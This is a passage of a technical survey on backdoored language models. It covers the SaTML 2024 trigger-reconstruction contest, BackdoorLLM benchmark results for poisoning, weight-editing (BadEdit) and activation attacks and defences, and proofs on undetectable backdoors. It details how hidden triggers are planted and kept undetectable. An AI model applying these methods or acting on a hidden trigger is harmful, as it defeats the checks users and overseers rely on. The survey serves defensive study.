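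For fixed triggers, the scanner may not need to find the attacker's exact words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that substitute words could also produce harmful answers from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Having several strings to find makes it easier for a defender to show that a model has a backdoor, but blocking the one they find may not stop the attack. An attacker who expects a scan can make the trigger more exact with negative samples like those of Huang and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists triggers trained this way among those the scanner may miss.

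## A trigger-finding contest and a common benchmark

In a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine learning security, the organisers planted backdoors in five language models and outside teams tried to find the triggers. The teams had no say in the attacks, unlike the researchers in the previous section, who chose the backdoors on which they tested their own defences. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries. *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark that first appeared in August 2024, runs many attacks and several defences under the same conditions.

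### How the contest worked

The organisers backdoored five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters by poisoning their human feedback data, using the method of Rando and Tramèr. Each model had a different trigger, which made it comply with harmful requests when added to the end of a prompt. One trigger was the Latin name of a plant, one was a string of digits and punctuation, one was a made-up word containing a digit, and two were short English sentences without spaces. To make every backdoor strong, the organisers poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate Rando and Tramèr had needed.

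For each model, a team submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens. The organisers added it to 2,300 questions that the teams had never seen, and an unpoisoned reward model scored the answers. If $M_j$ is model $j$, $t_j$ the team's string for it and $D$ the set of questions, the score is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D} r\big(q,\,M_j(q+t_j)\big)$$

The reward $r$ was high for safe answers, so the lowest score won. Strings could not contain instructions, and a string that always produced the same harmful answer did not count. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English.

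| Entry | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| No trigger | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The winner, TML, covered 91% of the distance between the score with no trigger and the score with the true triggers. Mitka covered 84%, and Cod covered 65%. Five teams had scores above zero, and one of them did slightly worse than no trigger.

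In a trial on other questions, random strings lowered the total from 12.6 to 4.2, which is 17% of the way to the total reached with the true triggers. Evidently, even nonsense unrelated to the backdoor makes these models somewhat less safe when it is added to a question.

### Comparing token embeddings

A vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ strings of five tokens, far too many to try. The two leading entrants narrowed the search by comparing the models with one another. All five models started from the same version of Llama 2, so their token embeddings, each a list of 4,096 numbers, were identical before the poisoned training. A trigger's tokens appeared unusually often in one model's training data, and both entrants assumed that this would shift those tokens' embeddings more in that model than in the others.

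For each pair of models $r$ and $s$, TML calculated the distance between the two embeddings of every token $i$:

$$d_i^{rs} = \big\|v_i^{(r)} - v_i^{(s)}\big\|_2$$

It then listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances for each pair of models. A token from model 2's trigger should be on all four lists that compare model 2 with another model, while a token from model 3's trigger should usually be on only one of those, the list for models 2 and 3. TML therefore kept only the tokens on all four of a model's lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for each of models 2 to 5, and 480 for model 1. With 62 candidates, there are about 900 million strings of five tokens.

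TML searched these by trial and error. It started with a random string, replaced one token at a time, and kept the new token if the reward model rated the answers as more harmful.

Because models 1 and 4 often refused in nearly the same words, TML could also calculate which tokens would most reduce the probability of that refusal and search among the best 1,024. This search looks for anything that stops the model from refusing and doesn't use differences between the models.

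Mitka averaged each token's distance over the other four models, then read the resulting tokens and filled in what was missing from some triggers. For model 5, only four word fragments stood out, and Mitka guessed that two more would turn them into a sentence about global warming. To order the tokens, Mitka measured how differently the five models represented each arrangement in their last layer, which takes much less computation than generating and scoring answers. The entry contained model 4's trigger exactly and model 5's without its final exclamation mark.

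### What a defender could learn from the contest

A real defender would seldom have four other models that differ only in their poisoned data. Rando and colleagues name this as the main limitation of the two best entries. A defender who downloads a fine-tuned model could compare it with the public base model, but harmless fine-tuning also changes embeddings, and the contest did not test how well the trigger would stand out. An attacker who controls the training can also keep the embeddings fixed, as many people already do when they train low-rank adapters.

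The high poisoning rate also made the trigger easier to find. At 25%, the trigger was in about 10,500 of the 42,000 training prompts, compared with about 2,100 at 5%. The organisers leave open whether the same methods would find a trigger that appeared less often.

Cod's entry better shows what a defender could do with a single model. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixed and altered its five best strings and kept the ones that made harmful answers more likely. It still needed examples of harmful answers, which came from a model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned earlier. The method worked fairly well on four of the models but barely worked on model 5.

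The scoring also rewards strings unrelated to the planted backdoor. TML's string for model 4 shared no token with the true trigger, yet it got a better (lower) score, −7.1 compared with −5.2. The report says that this was the only string to beat a true trigger, but its detailed results include a second one for the same model, which scored −6.0. TML's extra points on model 4 made up for part of its weak result on model 1. If scores had been capped at the true trigger's, TML would have covered 88% of the distance instead of 91%.

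One team submitted the same string, apparently a nickname, for all five models. It had little effect on most of them but lowered model 1's average reward from 2.7 to −3.8, which is 45% of the way to the true trigger's score. A low score therefore does not show that a team found anything the attacker planted. Several teams adapted search methods designed to jailbreak ordinary models, so similar searches could also find harmful strings in a model without a backdoor.

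The teams knew that all five models had backdoors, so the contest measured how well they could reconstruct a trigger and did not provide a false alarm rate. A defender deciding whether to trust a downloaded model would also need that rate.

### The design of BackdoorLLM

*BackdoorLLM* covers four ways to make a language model misbehave: poisoned training data, edited weights, changes to the model's internal activations while it runs, and false steps in worked examples, the method of *BadChain*. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, Li, Huang and colleagues report more than 200 experiments with eight attacks. Five of the eight poison the training data and differ in their triggers:

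- a made-up word at a random place in the prompt;
- a short phrase about OpenAI at the start;
- a phrase giving the current year at the start;
- one of these three, chosen at random for each poisoned sample;
- all three in the same prompt.

The benchmark names these attacks after earlier ones, but some of its versions are simpler. Yan, Yadav and colleagues used any question about a topic as the trigger, whereas the benchmark adds a fixed phrase, which is easier for a model to learn and for a defender to find. Huang, Zhao and colleagues used negative samples to make the model ignore an incomplete trigger, but Li, Huang and colleagues describe no such samples for the benchmark's combined trigger. Results for the benchmark's version of an attack therefore may not apply to the original.

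The backdoors make the model label any film review negative, start its answer with an insult, refuse to answer, or comply with a harmful request. In the fine-tuning data for the jailbreak backdoor, 400 harmful requests with the trigger had harmful answers, and 400 without it had safe answers. Half of the data was therefore poisoned, which only an attacker who trains the model could easily arrange.

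### Data poisoning with and without the trigger

In the table below, the first figure in each pair is the untriggered rate and the second is the attack success rate (ASR). Both are averages over the five attacks, recalculated from the individual results because some of the paper's averages do not match them.

| Model | Negative label | Insult | Refusal | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.6% → 96.1% | 2.0% → 33.2% | 1.4% → 84.1% | 34.0% → 84.2% |
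| Llama 2 13B | 58.4% → 97.5% | 2.1% → 57.2% | 1.0% → 90.1% | 10.3% → 89.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4% → 98.7% | 3.9% → 48.8% | 0.3% → 82.1% | 36.0% → 84.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.1% → 98.2% | 1.1% → 53.3% | 0.3% → 85.3% | 57.6% → 88.9% |

Film reviews had the highest ASRs, but many of the reviews are negative anyway, so the trigger added only 38 to 49 percentage points. It added 82 to 89 points for refusals, where the backdoored models almost never misbehaved without it.

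Llama 2 13B and Mistral had similar ASRs on harmful requests, but the trigger had a much larger effect on Llama. It raised compliance from 10.3% to 89.8% in Llama and from 57.6% to 88.9% in Mistral. The unpoisoned Mistral already complied with 84.5% of harmful requests, so the fine-tuning made it safer on prompts without the trigger, probably because half of the fine-tuning examples were safe answers. The trigger mostly restored the model's earlier behaviour. When prompts contained the trigger words, the unpoisoned Mistral complied with 83.2% of harmful requests, so the poisoning raised compliance by less than 6 points.

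The same kind of training weakened refusals in Llama 2 7B, where compliance without a trigger rose from 21.1% to an average of 34.0%. The baseline may be imprecise. All the unpoisoned figures for the two Llama 2 models are multiples of 1/19, so they could come from as few as 19 requests.

The phrase giving the year was the least reliable trigger, producing an insult only 5% to 13% of the time, depending on the model. Li, Huang and colleagues suspect that a number is not distinctive enough to form a strong association. This can't be the whole reason, because in Llama 2 13B the same kind of phrase produced a refusal 93.3% of the time but an insult only 13.2% of the time. The safety training of these models may make insults harder to teach than refusals. The test may also have been mismatched, since the paper describes the trigger as the year 2024 but its examples of triggered insults and refusals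 give 2023.

A further experiment varied the number of poisoned samples for the jailbreak backdoor. Increasing it from 100 to 400 raised the ASR only a little. The ASR rose from 82.7% to 87.9% with the made-up word, and from 81.2% to 89.5% and from 85.5% to 94.9% with the other two single triggers. The paper gives no untriggered rates for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the attacks with fewer samples were as well hidden.

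### Editing the weights

Data poisoning requires some form of training. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates a change to a few weight matrices. It assumes an attacker who downloads an open model, edits it, and uploads the result as a competitive general-purpose model.

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. One way to interpret its final matrix $W$ is as a memory. When it receives a vector $k$, called a key, it returns another vector, $v = Wk$, called a value. Researchers had already used this idea to change individual facts in a model, such as who runs a company. A backdoor is harder to add because the trigger has to work in any text and its key changes with the surrounding words. *BadEdit* therefore uses several keys:

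1. It inserts the trigger, a rare word or phrase, into about 15 example texts and records the key at the trigger's position in each. These keys form the columns of a matrix $K_b$.
2. For each example, it searches for the value that makes the attacker's answer most probable. These values form $V_b$.
3. It calculates a change $\Delta$ to $W$ that links the keys to the new values and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

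If $K$ contains keys from ordinary text and $R = V_b - WK_b$ is the correction needed, the third step minimises

$$\|\Delta K_b - R\|^2 + \|\Delta K\|^2$$

The first term is small when the backdoor works, and the second when the model treats ordinary text as before. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = R K_b^{\top}\big(C + K_b K_b^{\top}\big)^{-1}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

The method spreads this correction over several neighbouring layers. It also adds a similar change for the same examples without the trigger, so the model keeps answering them correctly.

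The formula gives one reason to choose a rare trigger. With a single key $k$, the edit achieves a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the intended correction, where $s = k^{\top}C^{-1}k$ measures how unusual the key is. The edit achieves 90% of the correction when $s$ is 9 and half when $s$ is 1. A common word would have a key similar to many others, so the second term would limit the change. Li, Li and colleagues give two other reasons: users are unlikely to type a rare trigger by accident, and later training on clean data is less likely to remove the backdoor.

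They report that the edit takes about two minutes, achieves an ASR of up to 100%, and survives later fine-tuning. For comparison, they conventionally fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 15 examples. The ASR was 73.65%, and performance on an unrelated reading comprehension test fell by about 25%. Using all 67,349 available examples raised the ASR to 99.37% but reduced performance on the unrelated test even more.

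### BadEdit on newer models

Li, Huang and colleagues repeated the attack for *BackdoorLLM* with 13 examples for film reviews and 23 for news articles. The target labels were "negative" and "sports". The table gives the untriggered rate and the ASR for prompts with and without worked examples.

| Model | Reviews, no examples | Reviews, with examples | News, no examples | News, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
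| GPT-2 1.5B | 58.9% → 99.5% | 49.7% → 98.6% | 27.5% → 98.6% | 26.9% → 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.0% → 88.6% | 56.9% → 65.5% | 34.1% → 85.9% | 48.5% → 55.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.1% → 60.7% | 48.0% → 71.1% | 31.7% → 57.0% | 39.5% → 65.2% |

The attack worked very well on GPT-2 and less well on the newer models, but the decline was uneven. On film reviews, with no worked examples in the prompt, the trigger added 38 points in Llama 2, compared with 41 in GPT-2. Adding correct examples reduced the effect to 9 points in Llama 2 but increased it from 13 points to 23 in Llama 3.

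Li, Huang and colleagues also treat the untriggered rates as a sign of remaining vulnerability. But if the test set is balanced, a clean classifier would label about half of the reviews negative, so a rate near 50% is no evidence of a backdoor.

On a third task, the trigger made almost no difference in Llama 2 and added about 6 points in Llama 3, compared with more than 50 in GPT-2. The nature of this task is unclear because the results label it sentiment steering, while the set-up description mentions a fact-checking dataset with "Hungarian" as the target answer.

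According to Li, Huang and colleagues, larger models resist the attack because they have many redundant parameters, which makes it harder to find the few that matter. But the experiment does not isolate size, because the Llama models also had safety training and the attack used the original choice of layers. Layers that suit GPT-2 may not suit a model with a different number of layers and different training. In one test on reviews, the attack reached an ASR of 98.2% on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and the same architecture as Llama 2, so the architecture alone can't explain the weaker results. Testing several sizes from one family, with the layers chosen separately for each, would help separate the other explanations. The re-test did not examine the claim about surviving fine-tuning.

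### Changing activations while the model runs

Another attack in *BackdoorLLM*, the Trojan Activation Attack, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker computes the difference between the model's internal activations for safe answers and those for harmful answers from a model without safety training, then adds it to the model's activations as it runs. The term "backdoor" fits poorly here, because the attacker needs control of the running system and the user's input contains no trigger.

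The added vector raised the share of toxic answers in Llama 2 7B from 17.3% to 82.9%. In Llama 2 13B, compliance with harmful requests fell slightly, from 28.3% to 25.4%, with free-form prompts, but rose from 25.2% to 98.5% with prompts that gave the model two answers to choose from. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that the attack does not work for jailbreaking more capable models, but this fits only the free-form result.

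They also had to search for the right vector strength for each model and task, and they accepted answers with a perplexity of up to 200. Zhang and colleagues classed text with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish in their pre-training experiments. The two limits are not directly comparable because perplexity depends on the model used to measure it, but some of the answers counted as successful here may have been barely readable.

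### Seven defences on one model

*BackdoorLLM* tests defences only against data poisoning. One of the seven defences uses GPT-4 to check prompts for triggers, but GPT-4 had trouble recognising those for the refusal backdoor. The other six change the model or how it generates text. The table gives the average ASR over the five attacks on Llama 2 7B.

| Defence | Refusal | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
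| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Storing the weights in 4 bits | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Removing half of the weights | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen, which checks tokens against a second model | 0.09% | 42.2% |
| CROW, which smooths the changes between layers | 4.7% | 85.6% |

The 84.2% for harmful requests without a defence comes from the benchmark's main results. In the May 2025 version of the paper, the table of defences instead gives 96.14%, along with five individual figures that exactly match the film review results, almost certainly because of a copying error. The paper also says that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes increased the ASR. This is true relative to the main jailbreak results, but not relative to the table of defences, where every CROW result is lower than the corresponding result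 without a defence.

The error makes all six defences look at least somewhat useful, with reductions of 10 to 54 points. With the correct figures, CleanGen halved the average, and the other five changed it by less than 1.5 points in either direction.

The 42.2% understates how well CleanGen worked, because the backdoored models complied with 33.95% of harmful requests even without a trigger (the paper gives 33.26%). The trigger originally added about 50 points to that rate, and with CleanGen the ASR was only about 8 points above it. For the phrase about OpenAI, the ASR fell to 35.4%, slightly below the untriggered rate of 38.4%. CleanGen was less effective against the combination of all three triggers, where the ASR fell from 84.9% to 53.5%, compared with an untriggered rate of 27.3%. The paper does not report how often the models complied without a trigger while CleanGen was running, so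 the trigger's remaining effect could be larger or smaller than these differences.

CleanGen's average ASR of 0.09% on refusals is suspiciously low. The test set had 200 prompts, so a single successful attack would give an ASR of 0.5%, yet the five results range from 0.03% to 0.13%. They might be averages over many runs, or proportions that should read 3% to 13%. Min and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the benchmark, had found CleanGen much less effective against refusal backdoors. CleanGen probably reduces these backdoors, but the benchmark is weak evidence that it eliminates them.

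The two papers also report very different results for each of the other defences. With no defence, both report an ASR of 94.5% for a refusal backdoor in Llama 2 7B with the made-up word as the trigger.

| Defence | Min and colleagues | BackdoorLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 98.5% | 70.1% |
| Storing the weights in 4 bits | 46.1% | 97.9% |
| Removing weights | 81.7% | 22.0% |
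| CROW | 19.6% | 11.7% |

Different methods explain part of this. Min and colleagues removed the smallest weights, while the benchmark used a newer technique that also considers the activations. The benchmark also ran CROW at the stronger setting recommended for refusals, which may explain CROW's lower figure there. Still, storing the weights in 4 bits seemed to help considerably in one paper and not at all in the other. Defences with the same name can evidently give different results, even on what appears to be the same model.

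The benchmark uses perplexity to check whether a defence damages the model. Removing half the weights raised perplexity from about 7.7 to 11.9, a clear loss of quality. For the refusal backdoors, perplexity with CleanGen or a changed sampling temperature was the same as without a defence. Neither method alters the weights, so the test probably measured the model itself and not the text produced with the defence in place.

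This matters most for the sampling temperature $T$, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. The model samples a token that has probability $p$ at $T = 1$ with a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. The best setting against refusals was 3.0. If one token has a probability of 90% and 32,000 others share the remaining 10% equally, a model at that temperature would choose the first token only about 0.2% of the time. Many systems exclude very unlikely tokens, which would reduce this effect, but such a high temperature could stop a fixed refusal just by making the text incoherent. A defender would also need to know the trigger to find the best temperature this way, because the search compares ASRs.

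Li, Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why jailbreak backdoors were harder to remove. A refusal backdoor always gives much the same answer, which a defence can learn to suppress, whereas harmful answers vary with the request. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. The repair data may be a third reason, because the 100 clean examples came from Alpaca, which consists mostly of harmless instructions and so teaches a model little about when to refuse.

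Slides for the NeurIPS 2025 presentation, *Backdoors on LLMs*, list the lack of an effective defence against jailbreak backdoors as a problem for future work. This is fair for five of the six defences in the table but too pessimistic for CleanGen. The benchmark also omits BEEAR, which was designed for jailbreak backdoors and did well against them in its designers' own tests.

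## What has been proved about detecting and removing backdoors

Unlike a benchmark, a proof covers every attack or defence that meets its assumptions. To get away from "cat-and-mouse games" between attackers and detectors, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker who trains a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

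### What "undetectable" means

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers the classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant digits. The key determines the small change to each input, so the trigger is not a fixed word or patch.

Let $h$ be a classifier from the honest training procedure and $\tilde h$ one from the attacker's. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ gives almost the same verdicts on both:

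$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The number $\lambda$ is roughly the length of the key, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than $1/\lambda^c$ for every constant $c$. The definition has a black-box version, in which the test can only send inputs to the classifier, and a white-box version, in which it also has the architecture and all the weights.

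The black-box result covers any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a component that treats one part of the input as a signature of the rest and changes the output if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't hide it.

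The white-box result covers far fewer models, only two types of network with a single hidden layer of random features. The attacker uses the customer's own data and training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for one type relies on the assumption, common in modern cryptography, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for the other relies on a different hardness assumption. The lattice-based backdoor is easy to copy because the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find the key.

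An undetectable backdoor may give its owner no advantage over other attackers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Their own backdoor gives its owner a provable advantage in deep networks, and even a test with unlimited computing power could hardly detect it. But the network must begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The backdoor also has a different effect, making two distinct inputs produce nearly the same output.

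### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural network classifiers trained by any method, provided that the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or training data.

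The theorem assumes one-way functions and an efficient form of indistinguishability obfuscation. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. Cryptographers have constructed such methods from well-studied assumptions, but the methods are still far too slow for practical use.

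The honest developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logical gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts it back into a network. The attacker does the same but, before obfuscating, adds a hidden check that passes only if part of the input is a secret string of $\lambda$ bits. The circuit contains only the $2\lambda$ bits that a pseudorandom generator produces from the secret, which no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. If those bits really were random, almost certainly no input would pass the check, since the generator can produce at most $2^\lambda$ of the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings. The circuit would then behave exactly like the honest one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. A test that recognised the backdoored circuit would therefore have to break either the generator or the obfuscation. A signature check, as in the earlier black-box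 construction, prevents people who have seen triggered inputs from making new ones.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues hide the secret in the wording of the prompt, because text has no insignificant digits to change. They assume, but don't construct, a function that can encode any string of bits in any prompt, and they suggest deliberate typing errors as an illustration. They also leave for future work how to protect the trigger from being copied. The construction is theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues object that even its honest models are contrived, because they have to contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem doesn't prove that a language model trained and released in the usual way can carry an undetectable backdoor.

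### A game with a random trigger

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who receives a model and an input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The models are functions from a known class $\mathcal F$ that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
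2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a random input or $f^*$ and the trigger, and has to decide which. The defender can examine the function completely and draw further inputs from $\mathcal D$.

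The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins this game with at least that probability against every attacker.

Suppose the inputs are the 1,024 ten-bit codes, all equally likely, and each function in the class accepts (outputs 1 on) exactly one code. The attacker starts with the function that accepts code $a$. Unless the random trigger happens to be $a$, the backdoored function must accept the trigger and therefore reject $a$, so the two functions differ on 2 of the 1,024 codes, or about 0.2%. The defender receives a function and a code, and can report a backdoor whenever the function accepts the code. This is wrong only if the random input or trigger is $a$, so the defender wins with probability 1,023/1,024.

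The attacker must choose $f$ before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, they could start with the function that accepts $x^*$ and replace it with one that accepts some other random code. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would then see a function that accepts one random code and an unrelated random input, and could only guess. Christiano and colleagues therefore require a backdoor strategy that works for a trigger the attacker did not choose.

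### VC dimension and learnability

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. In the example, the VC dimension is 1 because a single code can get either answer, but no pair of codes can get every combination, since no function accepts both.

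If the class instead contains every possible table of answers to the 1,024 codes, its VC dimension rises to 1,024. An attacker can start with a random table and flip only the trigger's entry. The result is still a random table, so the defender can do no better than guess, even though the attacker has changed fewer answers than before.

For a class of VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible confidence, if the defender has unlimited computing power, is

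$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof gives a confidence of at least $1-15d\varepsilon$ whenever that is better than guessing. With $d = 1{,}000$ and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. With a VC dimension of a billion, the same bound beats guessing only if the attacker changes fewer than about one answer in 30 billion. Large neural networks are very flexible, so the bound offers them little protection.

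The defender detects a backdoor by learning what the function would answer without one. They draw a small sample of inputs, label it with the function they received, and use the labeled sample to predict the answer to the suspicious input. The sample will usually miss the few inputs where the attacker changed the function's answer. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and reports a backdoor if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

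The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning a fast algorithm can, with high probability, produce a nearly correct copy of any function in the class from labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues proved that every such class is also efficiently defendable. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where every program can consult a shared random function.

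Defence can also be much faster than learning, as it is for small decision trees. A decision tree tests the input's bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes tests of 17 different bits to reach receives only one input in 131,072. To change the answer on the trigger and almost nowhere else, the attacker needs a leaf that few inputs reach, so the path to it must be long. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, ordinary inputs reach leaves this deep less than 1% of the time. The defender therefore only has to count the bits tested. For a tree of this size, the proof guarantees 99% confidence if the attacker changes fewer than one answer in ten billion.

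No efficient defense works for all circuits of polynomial size, under the same two assumptions that Kalavasis and colleagues make. The attacker takes a circuit whose answers look random, flips its answer on the trigger, and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender who receives this circuit and the trigger can do hardly better than guess at random. Neural networks can compute any circuit of polynomial size, so no efficient defender can win this game for all networks.

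### Why the results are compatible

A defender who cannot find a trigger may still be able to recognise one. In the signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so searching for a trigger is infeasible. But a defender who has read the public key in the weights can check each incoming input for a valid signature. The undetectability theorems concern a defender who must judge a model without a suspicious input, whereas Christiano and colleagues give the defender that input and do not let the attacker choose the trigger. Both lines of work show that the attacker can evade detection when the model is an obfuscated circuit.

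A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Further training may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent on any loss leaves its weights unchanged. They suggest instead averaging the classifier's answers over many slightly noisy copies of the input. This neutralises changes to the input that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger ones.

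Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, defend against backdoors by using known properties of the correct answers. In the simplest case, the correct answer is a linear function $g$ of the input's bits, so $g(x) = g(x+r) - g(r)$ for any $r$, with the arithmetic done modulo 2. The defender picks $r$ at random, runs the model on $x+r$ and $r$ instead of the suspicious input $x$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%, whatever trigger $x$ contains. The method needs no access to the weights, and the researchers extend it to functions that are only approximately linear or polynomial. Nobody knows of such a formula for the correct answer to an ordinary question in English.

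### What this leaves open about poisoned data

In most of the experiments described earlier, the attacker could only add or alter training data. The attackers in these theorems can do more, such as choosing the random numbers or writing the function directly. The impossibility results therefore don't apply to data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning would be detectable, because existing detectors find statistical traces of it, but they don't prove this. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), no poisoning attack is guaranteed to evade every efficient test.

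The defendability results cover weaker attackers only if the poisoned model matches the clean model on nearly all inputs and the trigger is a random input. An attacker who picks a rare word and uses it in many prompts doesn't meet the second condition. A developer who still has the training data, however, knows more than the game's defender, and Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender knows how the function was made.

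Proofs about poisoning have mostly concerned whether the attack works. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves that a single poisoned sample can be enough to backdoor these models, even if the attacker doesn't know the individual clean samples. Earlier theoretical results applied only when the attacker poisoned a substantial share of the data. The paper leaves open whether such a sample could be made provably undetectable.

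*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a limit on what poisoning can hide. Suppose the model gets information about the trigger rule only through the labels of the poisoned data, meaning which examples get the attacker's response. If training on this data installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises the same triggers. So if a rule, such as a signature check, is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, an attacker can't install it through poisoned labels.

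Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. With an easy secret rule (whether the number in one position is at least 512), the attacker's model distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy after 10,000 poisoned triggers. The defender's model reached 85% to 93%. With a hard rule based on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both models stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. The attacker's model memorised many of its training examples but could not recognise new triggers. Sequences this short are not cryptographically secure, so the experiment shows only that the usual training method fails to learn the rule.

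The theorem assumes that the defender has representative inputs and knows which of them are triggers, and getting these inputs and labels is often the hardest part. In one experiment, Kaneko used the trigger-search method PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and labelled them by the backdoored model's responses. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, this approach worked as well as having the true labels, but with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the attacker's exact response as its target, which a real defender may not know.

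The result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also excludes attacks whose training inputs are optimised against a secret key or differ in kind from the inputs used later. An early attack on face recognition falls into the second group because it used a fainter pattern in training than in use. No theorem described here establishes whether a developer who has the weights of a poisoned language model, but no example of its trigger, can efficiently find out that the backdoor exists.
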